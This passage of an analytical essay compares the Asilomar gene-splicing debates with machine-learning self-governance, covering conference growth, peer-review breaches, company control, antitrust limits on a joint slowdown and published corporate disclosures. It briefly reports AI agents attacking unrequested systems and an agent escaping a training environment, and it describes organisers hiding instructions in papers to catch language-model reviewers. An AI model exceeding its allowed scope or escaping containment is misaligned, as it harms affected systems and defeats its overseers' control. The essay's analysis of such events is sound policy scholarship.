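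The race to clone the insulin gene then tested the guidelines. In early 1977 a researcher at UCSF used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory kept working with the resulting bacteria after it discovered the breach, though it eventually destroyed them. An observer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech's partners instead built an artificial gene from chemicals, which fell outside the strictest rules because those rules addressed the risk of moving unknown stretches of natural DNA. This was legal and arguably safer. Genentech's approach also suggests that companies could follow the guidelines rigorously partly because they could choose projects that the guidelines hardly restricted.

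### What the organisers kept off the agenda

Baltimore announced at the start of the meeting that weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings would not be discussed. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but did not. An open letter from the activist group Science for the People, calling for public participation, reached the delegates on the third day, but they never formally discussed it.

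Berg defended these limits by arguing that the excluded problems were still far off, while the planned experiments were not. He and Baltimore both told Grace that the meeting succeeded largely because it stuck to scientific questions. They may well be right that a broader agenda would have produced no agreement. But the resulting agreement covered only accidents, not deliberate uses of the technique. Governments dealt with weapons separately through the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that came into effect a month after Asilomar, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*.

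Even on accidents, the participants agreed less than the vote suggests. The organisers edited the statement after the participants had approved it, and declined to publish one working group's report in full because it might look like a minority report. Cohen said that people who disagreed had been afraid to speak. He had obvious reasons to dislike the restrictions, but he was not the only one to complain about the atmosphere.

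### Cambridge and the limits of self-policing

In June 1976, on the evening federal officials announced the NIH guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on recombinant DNA. Harvard and MIT, both in the city, wanted to do the research. The city set up a review board, made up mostly of non-scientists, and threatened to ban the work if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. The board met in public twice a week that autumn, with researchers explaining their experiments and opponents and supporters debating safety measures. In February 1977 the city council unanimously passed an ordinance that went beyond the NIH guidelines and provided for a five-person biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. The ordinance contradicts the statement in the National Library of Medicine's history that none of the legal controls proposed at federal,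 state or local level became law.

Aidinoff and Kaiser base much of their case against self-policing on Cambridge. They argue that Asilomar was a small part of a longer process in which residents, doctors and officials also had a say. Residents of several other cities, including Ann Arbor and Princeton, held similar debates, and none of these cities simply accepted the scientists' recommendations. The extra rules did not drive research away from Cambridge, which became one of the world's centres of biotechnology. Aidinoff and Kaiser attribute this partly to the clarity and trust that the process created, but the presence of Harvard and MIT must also explain a good deal of it.

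Berg gives the scientists more of the credit. In his view, the public trusted them because they had raised the alarm about their own work, at some sacrifice, before anyone could accuse them of hiding anything. More than a tenth of the people at Asilomar were journalists, who were free to report the quarrels afterwards. Berg argues that the matter was settled before a lasting opposition could form.

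This last claim is hard to reconcile with the record. By Fredrickson's account, about five years of recriminations followed the meeting, with bills in Congress and attempts to stop the research in court. Berg himself came to believe that Congress lost interest in a ban mainly because the founding of Genentech showed that the research could make money. Still, he has a point about who spoke first, since the hearings would probably have gone worse for the biologists if a journalist had discovered the SV40 experiment. The scientists' candour seems to have persuaded others to listen to them, and outsiders then settled some of the questions that the scientists had left out.

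### Berg's doubts and the anniversary meeting of 2025

People have often called for another Asilomar, and AI researchers borrowed the name and the venue for a set of principles in 2017. Berg doubted that the model would suit later disputes. In 1974 the issue was new, the warning came from the researchers themselves, and everyone at the meeting wanted the science to continue. Later disputes, such as the one over embryonic stem cells, involved religious and ethical convictions that people would not compromise on, and often economic self-interest. Berg thought a conference on such a subject would end in acrimony, and that only ordinary politics could settle it. In 2008 he added that publicly funded scientists should work out regulation with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated the research.

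An anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 partly supported his view. About 300 people from 25 countries attended, including artists, ethicists, and company and government representatives. They split up to work on five themes, including bioweapons, artificial cells and the use of AI in biology. They did not agree on a joint statement. Instead, groups of participants spent three months drafting what the organisers called entreaties, and 27 of these won the support of at least a tenth of the attendees, the threshold for publication, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

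Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025*, a blog post from August 2026, contrasts the results of the two meetings. In 1975 the scientists made a commitment about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into rules. The 2025 meeting produced entreaties, which are requests to other people and so give a regulator no commitment to enforce. The comparison is a little unfair, since the organisers in 2025 wanted a range of views and had no moratorium to end. They also faced a problem that the biologists of 1975 did not. One working group discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, whose developers had left viruses that infect people out of the training data. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had put such data back and posted the altered model online.

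### The five conditions in molecular biology

| Condition | Moratorium, 1974 to 1975 | NIH guidelines, from 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | Clear enough, since few groups used the technique | Clear for researchers with NIH grants, but companies stood outside |
| Shared norms | Disputed, but strong enough for seven months | Weaker in the race to clone insulin |
| Point of control | None in use | NIH funding |
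| Say over use | Little, and the organisers set the question aside | Little, as patents and companies became more important |
| Body that can decide and punish | Berg's committee, without sanctions | The NIH, with some cities adding rules |

The biologists did better than the physicists of 1939 on nearly every condition, except that both groups had little say over how their work was used. The biologists also had the advantage that their main funder, the NIH, was an agency they trusted, so letting it set the rules did not feel like giving up control. Frontier machine learning labs raise their own money, so no public funder could stop their work by withholding a grant.

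Timing also helped the biologists. They acted when university scientists had the skills and companies did not, though even then Stanford applied for a patent within four months of the Berg letter. In machine learning, companies are already ahead, and they would lose revenue and perhaps their lead in a pause, whereas most biologists in 1974 were postponing experiments for a few months. Machine learning researchers would also find it harder to write a list of experiments to postpone as short as Berg's, because a training run that produces a dangerous ability may look much like one that does not.

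## Rapid growth and the weakening of shared norms

The 1974 moratorium depended on molecular biology being a small field. Machine learning was also small in November 1987, when about 600 scientists met in Denver for the first meeting of what is now NeurIPS, the largest of the field's three main conferences. The 2026 meeting brings about 35,000 people to Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, according to *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026).

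### How fast the conferences have grown

NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*. That is growth of about 18 per cent a year. The conference accepted 5,290 papers in 2025 and 7,896 in 2026. If the acceptance rate was the same in both years, at just under a quarter, it received about 32,000 submissions in 2026.

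The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has grown much faster, from 6,538 submissions in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, or about 56 per cent a year. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports 76,159 authors on the 2026 papers. The third main conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, which it calls a significant increase on past years.

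The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs a broader conference. Counts of its 2026 submissions differ, mainly because some authors register an abstract and never send a paper. *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026) reports more than 30,000 abstracts, nearly 26,000 papers and around 70,000 distinct authors. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) cites an AAAI update that gives nearly 29,000 papers and 75,000 authors. On any of these counts, submissions grew by well over half in a year, from about 15,000. Many people submit to both AAAI and ICML, so adding the two conferences' author counts would not give the size of the field.

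### How newcomers learn the norms

New researchers learn a field's norms mostly from people who already hold them. A supervisor tells a student which results are solid enough to publish and which experiments not to run. Reviewing also teaches norms, because reviewers see what the other reviewers objected to and how the area chair, a more senior researcher who recommends a decision, weighed those objections. Concern for reputation gives people a reason to keep the norms, at least if they expect to deal with the same colleagues for decades. This account is based on common sense more than measurement, but if it is roughly right, a field can pass on its norms to only a limited number of newcomers at once.

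Some arithmetic shows how quickly newcomers come to dominate. Suppose a field has N members today and has grown by a fraction g each year. Then k years ago it had N/(1+g)^k members. If none of them has left, everyone else has joined since, and the newcomers' share of the field is

1 − (1+g)^(−k)

| Yearly growth | Joined in the last 3 years | Joined in the last 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 14% |
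| 18%, as at NeurIPS from 2020 to 2025 | 39% | 56% |
| 56%, as at ICML from 2023 to 2026 | 74% | 89% |

An American doctorate takes about five years, so at NeurIPS's rate of growth, more than half the field would have less experience than a student who is about to finish one. If 10 per cent of members leave every year and the field still grows by 18 per cent, 56 per cent of members will have joined in the last three years, compared with 39 per cent if nobody leaves.

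These figures probably overstate the growth because they count submissions rather than people, and 74 per cent is almost certainly too high for people. One researcher can submit several papers, and a paper that one conference rejects often turns up at the next. Many ICML authors used to submit elsewhere and are new only to ICML. Language models also make it easier to produce a paper, and Verma notes that the latest surge in submissions coincided with the models' rapid improvement.

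The size of AAAI's programme committee is a firmer figure because it counts people. The committee had over 28,000 members for 2026, nearly three times as many as the year before, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). Even if every earlier member returned, about two thirds of the committee had not served the year before. Some of them had surely reviewed for other conferences, but the paper also mentions the need to recruit from a wider and potentially less experienced pool. NeurIPS had the same trouble in 2025, when it had to find more of its area chairs among people who nominated themselves, and more of the chairs were new to the job.

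### Peer review under strain

Peer review offers better evidence about norms than most other research activities, because conferences have written rules and their organisers publish some of the breaches. The NeurIPS chairs reported that scores had become noisier in 2025. Some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or criticised the paper in private discussion with the area chair. The chairs also worried about fake reviewer accounts and collusion rings, groups of researchers who arrange to favour one another's papers. They therefore gave less weight to reviewers' own bids for papers, accepting that this might produce worse matches. In 11 cases they overturned a decision because one of the paper's authors had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. They still thought their decisions had, on balance, met the standards of earlier years.

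*Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the conference's old method would have created 950 pairs of reviewers in the first phase who had each bid for, and received, the other's paper. Such pairs could trade favourable reviews, though most may be innocent, since people with similar interests want to read each other's work. The new method removed all of these pairs and kept 97 per cent of the match quality.

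ICLR's rules for 2026 allowed authors and reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Many submissions nevertheless cited publications that did not exist, and the chairs rejected every paper in which they confirmed such a citation. Then someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of authors and reviewers for a large number of papers. Reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment followed immediately. The chairs restored all scores to what they had been before the authors' replies and brought in new area chairs. The episode suggests that anonymity had been restraining some people whom norms did not. It doesn't show that ICLR's members had abandoned their norms, because many of the offenders came from outside the community.

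For ICML 2026, the organisers gave each reviewer one of two rules. One banned language models at every stage of reviewing, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own wording, but not to judge the work. Every reviewer who asked for the permissive rule got it. The organisers also hid instructions in the papers covered by the ban, so that a language model reading one would include two particular phrases in its output. This caught 398 reviewers who had submitted papers of their own, and the organisers rejected 497 papers as a result.

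In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of the reviewers under the ban told Kim and colleagues that they had used a language model anyway. The true rate may be higher, because the survey left out reviewers the organisers had already caught. Under the permissive rule, 36.5 per cent admitted to at least one forbidden use. Reviewers who broke the rules often cited their workload or said they were unsure where to draw the line. The ban still changed behaviour. Among randomly assigned reviewers, an AI-text detector classed 48 per cent of reviews under the ban as human-written, against 35 per cent under the permissive rule. Detectors make mistakes, but the gap would be hard to explain if everyone had ignored the ban.

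Compliance with the ICML ban on using language models to write reviews compares poorly with 1974, when every laboratory seems to have observed the gene-splicing moratorium. The comparison is a little unfair, because a gene-splicing experiment is harder to hide than brief use of a chatbot. Rules about reviewing also don't cover what researchers owe the public, and someone who lets a language model draft a review might still refuse to publish a dangerous method. But the ICML ban was clear, carried a penalty, and required only some extra time from reviewers. A norm that asked researchers to give up a promising line of work would demand a much greater sacrifice.

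Growth is only part of the explanation. Language models arrived during the same years, and overworked reviewers in a field of any size would have been tempted to use them. The conferences have also failed to agree on a norm for newcomers to learn. A person who reviewed for all three main conferences in 2026 worked under three different policies on language models. NeurIPS, for example, bans them in reviewing except in one opt-in experiment.

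NeurIPS has had a similar problem with position papers, in which researchers argue about what their field should do. NeurIPS (2026) required people to write these papers substantially themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The chairs rejected 178 of the 969 submissions after a check for AI-written text. Even allowing for errors in the check, a fair number of people seem to have had AI write their arguments for them.

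AI can do some of the reviewing. AAAI gave each of 22,977 papers one AI-written review alongside the human ones, for less than a dollar per paper. Authors and committee members who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors. AAAI did not replace any human reviewers. Replacing them would reduce the workload, but it would also remove one of the ways newcomers learn what their colleagues will not accept.

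### Whether size is the cause

The example of the small AI community of the 1970s suggests that the field's size is not the main obstacle to restraint. In June 1972 ten men, nearly all of them computing researchers, met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the possible threats from intelligent machines. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. The organiser, Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, invited mainly friends and colleagues. They feared that people might lose control of systems too complex to understand, that computers would help "political megalomaniacs", and that there would be "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". In their joint conclusion, they nevertheless proposed no action and stated that the technology needed more time to develop.

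Powell considers it disingenuous to plead that it was too early, since the participants had speculated freely about the future, and suggests that money was one motive. Michie knew that British funding was about to shift away from his kind of research because of a review by the mathematician James Lighthill. During the preparations, "implications" replaced "responsibility" in the meeting's title, and benefits were added to the agenda. The timing supports money as a motive for Michie. Money explains less about John McCarthy, a leading American researcher who expected AI itself to help people choose between policies.

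The group also had a better excuse than Powell allows, because AI researchers in 1972 had no experiment to postpone comparable to those Berg's committee listed two years later. Laboratories were about to do the experiments on Berg's list.

The failure to follow up is harder to excuse. Michie asked for £4,000 to fund a two-year study and tried to hold another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but he could not find the money or enough participants. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a banker and the only participant from outside the field, told him that there "seemed rather little support" among the others. Held would probably have called this a failure to form a group able to decide. It happened among ten people who mostly knew one another, so small numbers are clearly not enough to form such a group.

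Judging by medicine, a large profession can still maintain shared norms. Medicine has millions of practitioners, and nearly all of them know its norms about consent and confidentiality, even if some break them. Doctors train for years under supervision before they practise alone, and licensing also helps maintain these norms. The newcomer formula does not include size, so a profession of ten million that grew by 3 per cent a year would have the same share of newcomers as a profession of a thousand growing at that rate. Rapid growth and the competition for money that already troubled Michie are therefore more likely than size to have weakened the field's norms.

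Growth can also bring in people with expertise that the older community lacked. The director of the Villa Serbelloni thought the 1972 group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. NeurIPS now attracts people from fields as different as statistical physics and psychology, though its chairs mention this mainly because it makes qualified reviewers harder to find. Newcomers sometimes start norms too. Two of the younger scientists at the 1973 Gordon Conference asked for the discussion that led to the Berg letter.

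Judging by the 1972 meeting, the older generation of AI researchers had few norms of restraint to pass on, so growth may not have weakened many. Growth is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to establish such a norm now. If the field grows at NeurIPS's rate, then even if every researcher were persuaded this year, about two in five researchers three years from now would never have heard the argument.

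## Company control of frontier research

At a frontier lab, the company owns the computers and its managers decide how to use them, so a norm would not stop a training run even if every researcher accepted it. A company researcher can refuse to help with a project but cannot postpone it, whereas a university biologist in 1974 could postpone an experiment without asking an employer.

### How research moved into companies

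Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. Universities produced one, companies and universities jointly produced five, and other organisations produced two. Among the companies, OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

These counts come from Epoch AI, a research group that picks the models by hand. Its criteria for a notable model include advancing the state of the art, historical significance and a high number of citations. These criteria probably favour organisations that can afford large training runs. A professor whose training method ended up in every company's models might not appear on the list. The 92 per cent is therefore a much better guide to who builds the leading models than to who came up with the ideas behind them.

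The shift to company control of frontier research took less than two decades, as Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented in *Science* in 2023. Thompson told MIT's business school, Sloan, that academics were being priced out.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who went to companies | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
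| Largest AI models built by companies | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Leading results on 20 standard tests that came from companies, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

By 2020, company researchers contributed to well under half of the conference papers, but companies built nearly all the largest models. University researchers still made up much of the community that writes and reviews papers, so a norm could spread at the conferences without reaching the people who decide on the largest training runs. Papers with company authors also receive about twice as many citations as others, according to research cited in *Who is leading in AI?* (2023).

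In many sciences, universities do most of the basic research and companies apply it. AI once had a similar division of labour, but Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* explains that a few companies erased it with their advantages in data, computing power and staff. The same model can now be both a scientific advance and a product. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and companies put it to use almost at once. Whoever chooses the products therefore also has considerable influence over basic research.

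### What the employer decides

A researcher who wants to test an idea on a frontier model needs the company's chips, data and permission. Even without forbidding a safety experiment, the company can stop it by giving the chips to another team. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024).

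Employment contracts usually make a researcher's results the company's property and forbid the researcher to disclose them. A company researcher may therefore not be free to publish a result or warn outsiders about it, whereas Szilard could withhold his own paper in 1940 and ask others to do the same. Until May 2024, OpenAI also pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped these terms after journalists reported them.

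Managers who answer to investors decide when to release a model. OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit structure in 2015 because they thought it was the most trustworthy structure for building very powerful AI. Four years later they added a for-profit arm to raise money for computing power and staff. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes the present situation as a race among a few companies for customers and investors' money, and doubts that such companies should police themselves.

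Company control does the most damage to researchers' say over how others use their results. It also weakens shared norms, because a manager's instruction counts for more than a colleague's disapproval, and because companies disclose less and less about how they train their best models. Membership is clearer in a company than at a conference, since a company knows who works for it. A company can also make rules, but only for its own staff, and dismiss those who break them.

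### The antitrust problem

Physicists and biologists who wanted their field to hold back mainly had to persuade one another. Companies that want to hold back together must also consider antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. The classic offence is a cartel, whose members agree to sell less so that they can charge more. AI companies that agreed to improve their models more slowly might have a better motive, but their customers would still get less than they would under free competition.

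Good motives are a weak defence in American antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price led to unsafe work, but the court would not accept the claim that competition itself was harmful as a defence.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, turned this into a practical question in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. AI was beginning to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed three steps:

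1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei called parts of the second step "legally challenging" and asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman replied that the companies do not need to wait for an exemption.

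Amodei published the essay on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed its proposals the same day. On 18 September, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the four companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company that decides on its own to slow down.

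Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, so the suit may well fail. It still gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives out of the conversations that a joint slowdown would require. A company that wants to slow down must then either risk liability by coordinating with its rivals or fall behind them by acting alone.

An antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Some senators tried to attach one to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as an attempt to shut out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push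 For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration's critics are also unenthusiastic, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreed slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

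The experts are probably right about much of this work. If two companies share a method for detecting deceptive behaviour in models, customers lose nothing. A joint slowdown is much harder to defend because it requires companies to agree on how fast to improve their products. The safest legal route, which even the plaintiffs accept, is for a government to impose the limit, but that would no longer be self-governance.

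### Why a few companies may be easier to restrain

Concentrating frontier research in a few companies also makes some kinds of restraint easier. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House on 29 September. Nobody could have gathered the roughly 70,000 authors who submitted papers to AAAI that year to make a similar agreement. However, Alibaba was not among the six, and the commitments depend on each company's willingness to keep them.

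A company can also stop work quickly. When one of its AI agents got out of a closed training environment in September, OpenAI halted work on its strongest models, by its own account, including both training runs and tests. No one can order a scattered academic field to pause in this way. Companies are also easier to hold to account because they have addresses, assets and reputations. These seem to have been among the reasons biotechnology companies followed the gene-splicing guidelines so closely after Asilomar.

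Employees also have some power. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The letter is strong evidence that staff can overrule the people formally in charge of a frontier lab, but much weaker evidence that they would do so for the sake of restraint. The board they defeated had a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors, and many of the employees stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares.

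A July 2026 statement is more encouraging on this point. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the number had passed 1,200 by 29 July. The signatories did not threaten to stop work. Within about two months, Amodei had adopted their phrase and much of their argument, but it is hard to tell how much the staff influenced their managers, because some senior managers had also signed.

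Recruitment may also quietly push companies toward responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when new employees had chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He writes that those companies nearly always became more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing the good influence of a company he runs, and he gives no figures, but his account is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce.

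This power depends on the companies needing their researchers. The July statement warns that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, threats to resign will worry them less, so employees who want a slower pace probably have more influence now than they will later.

### Promises to pause and proposals for limits

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and critics who signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety were still faulting it for this in November.

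Yet Anthropic did slow down later that year. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, adds that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are a real disadvantage in a fast race. But they are voluntary and Anthropic can end them, so they give its rivals little assurance. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He wants legislation that would apply to every frontier company.

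On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

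They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is a score for how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text consists of N tokens (words or parts of words), and the model gives each actual token xᵢ the probability p(xᵢ) after reading the ones before it. Then the loss L and the perplexity are

L = −(1/N) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂) + … + ln p(x_N)]

perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Lower scores are better, so a limit would be a floor that labs agreed not to go below. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for perplexity as a measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's own scores, while acknowledging that they would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

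Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using loss as a limit. He argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Abilities gained this way do not show up in the loss from the first stage.

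Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight models whose first stage of training reached the same perplexity. Their scores on an index of capability tests still rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75. On that estimate, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to the frontier labs, which would have a strong incentive to work harder on the later stages if the first were capped.

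Halving the speed would still help people who want time for safety research a good deal. The legal form of the limit may be as much of a problem as the measure. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's version, each lab could adopt the common limits individually, which is close to the separate decisions that the suing subscribers say they accept. Altman and Brockman ask the labs to agree, which is what the subscribers are suing over.

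Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it or what would happen to labs that did not. Outside evaluators like those Anthropic has begun to admit could check, but they would have no power to punish anyone.

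## Research papers that are also commercial products

Journal editors could hold back fission research in 1940 because physicists normally published a result before anyone could build on it. In machine learning, a company often releases a paper and the product it describes on the same day, without going through an editor.

### The older division of labour

In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the Second World War, made the best-known case for dividing the work between universities and companies. He described basic research as a fund of knowledge that industry and medicine could draw on. Scientists were expected to be open with one another, and the sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1942 that they regarded findings as common property and secrecy as a breach of their norms. Companies could keep secrets, but they were responsible for what they sold.

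In drug development, responsibility passes from the scientist who publishes a finding to the company that turns it into a product. A biochemist can publish evidence that a molecule blocks an enzyme without showing that it is safe to take. A company that wants to sell the molecule as a medicine has to run clinical trials and get a regulator's approval, and it may have to pay damages if the medicine harms people. The years between the paper and the product also give other scientists time to find mistakes.

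Research and commerce were never completely separate, as Stanford's 1974 patent application on gene cloning showed. The division between them also gave scientists an easy excuse to avoid responsibility, since other people decided how to use their results. But at each stage it was usually someone's job to check the work.

### From computer-vision papers to surveillance patents

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues traced research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, into patents. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2025. They collected more than 19,000 papers from the 1990 to 2020 proceedings of CVPR, the leading computer-vision conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from a list of surveillance terms.

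According to the 2023 preprint, half of the 1990s papers cited in patents were cited in surveillance patents. For papers from the 2010s, the share was 79 per cent, and the number of papers cited in surveillance patents had grown more than fivefold. The pattern was widespread across institutions. Among those with at least ten papers cited in patents, 74 per cent had most of those papers cited in surveillance patents.

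The team also read 100 papers and 100 citing patents closely. In the published version, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about people, according to Nature Asia. In the preprint, 68 per cent of the papers and patents combined dealt specifically with human bodies or body parts, such as faces.

These figures establish a strong link between the research and surveillance patents, but they don't measure how much surveillance resulted. A patent may mention surveillance in a long list of possible uses, and many patents never become products. Software that detects pedestrians extracts data about human bodies, but its purpose may be to keep cars from hitting people. The study also traces where research went but not how fast it got there. Companies' rapid adoption of the transformer is better evidence of speed.

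Kalluri and colleagues' close reading makes it harder for researchers to disclaim responsibility for how their work is used. One paper they quote explicitly defines "objects" to include parts of the human body. Another never mentions people in its text, but a figure includes the labels "person" and "person sitting" in tiny type. Most papers in the sample already dealt with data about people, so the patent holders did not have to think of a use that the researchers could not have foreseen.

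### How products came to appear as papers

OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-3. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mix of its training data. The GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, also looked like a research paper and contained many test results, but it left out the model's size, data, computing power and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The first reason is commercial, while the second resembles Szilard's reason for wanting to keep fission research secret. Outsiders could not tell how much each had influenced the decision.

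*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which rates companies on what they disclose about their main models, scored GPT-4 at 100 per cent for information on its capabilities, but 20 per cent for data and 14 per cent for compute. OpenAI had disclosed enough for customers to learn a good deal about what GPT-4 did, but not enough for scientists to repeat the work.

With GPT-4, OpenAI also published a system card, a document describing a model's risks, the tests for them and the safeguards against them. Frontier labs now usually publish one with each major model. Some cards run to hundreds of pages and report behaviour that embarrasses the company. But the company chooses most of the tests and decides what to publish, and no peer reviewer can require another experiment before the model goes on sale.

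Disclosure improved and then declined. The index's average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that it then fell to 40. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, because the researchers rewrote many of the 100 questions and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. But OpenAI's own score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37, while those of Amazon, Anthropic and Google fell by between two and six.

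Some companies also stopped disclosing some information, which a change of questions cannot explain. AI21 Labs, for example, revealed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Most companies still publish test results, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately reports how much its training data overlaps with the test questions, which matters because a model may do well on questions it has already seen.

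### How companies used a public ranking

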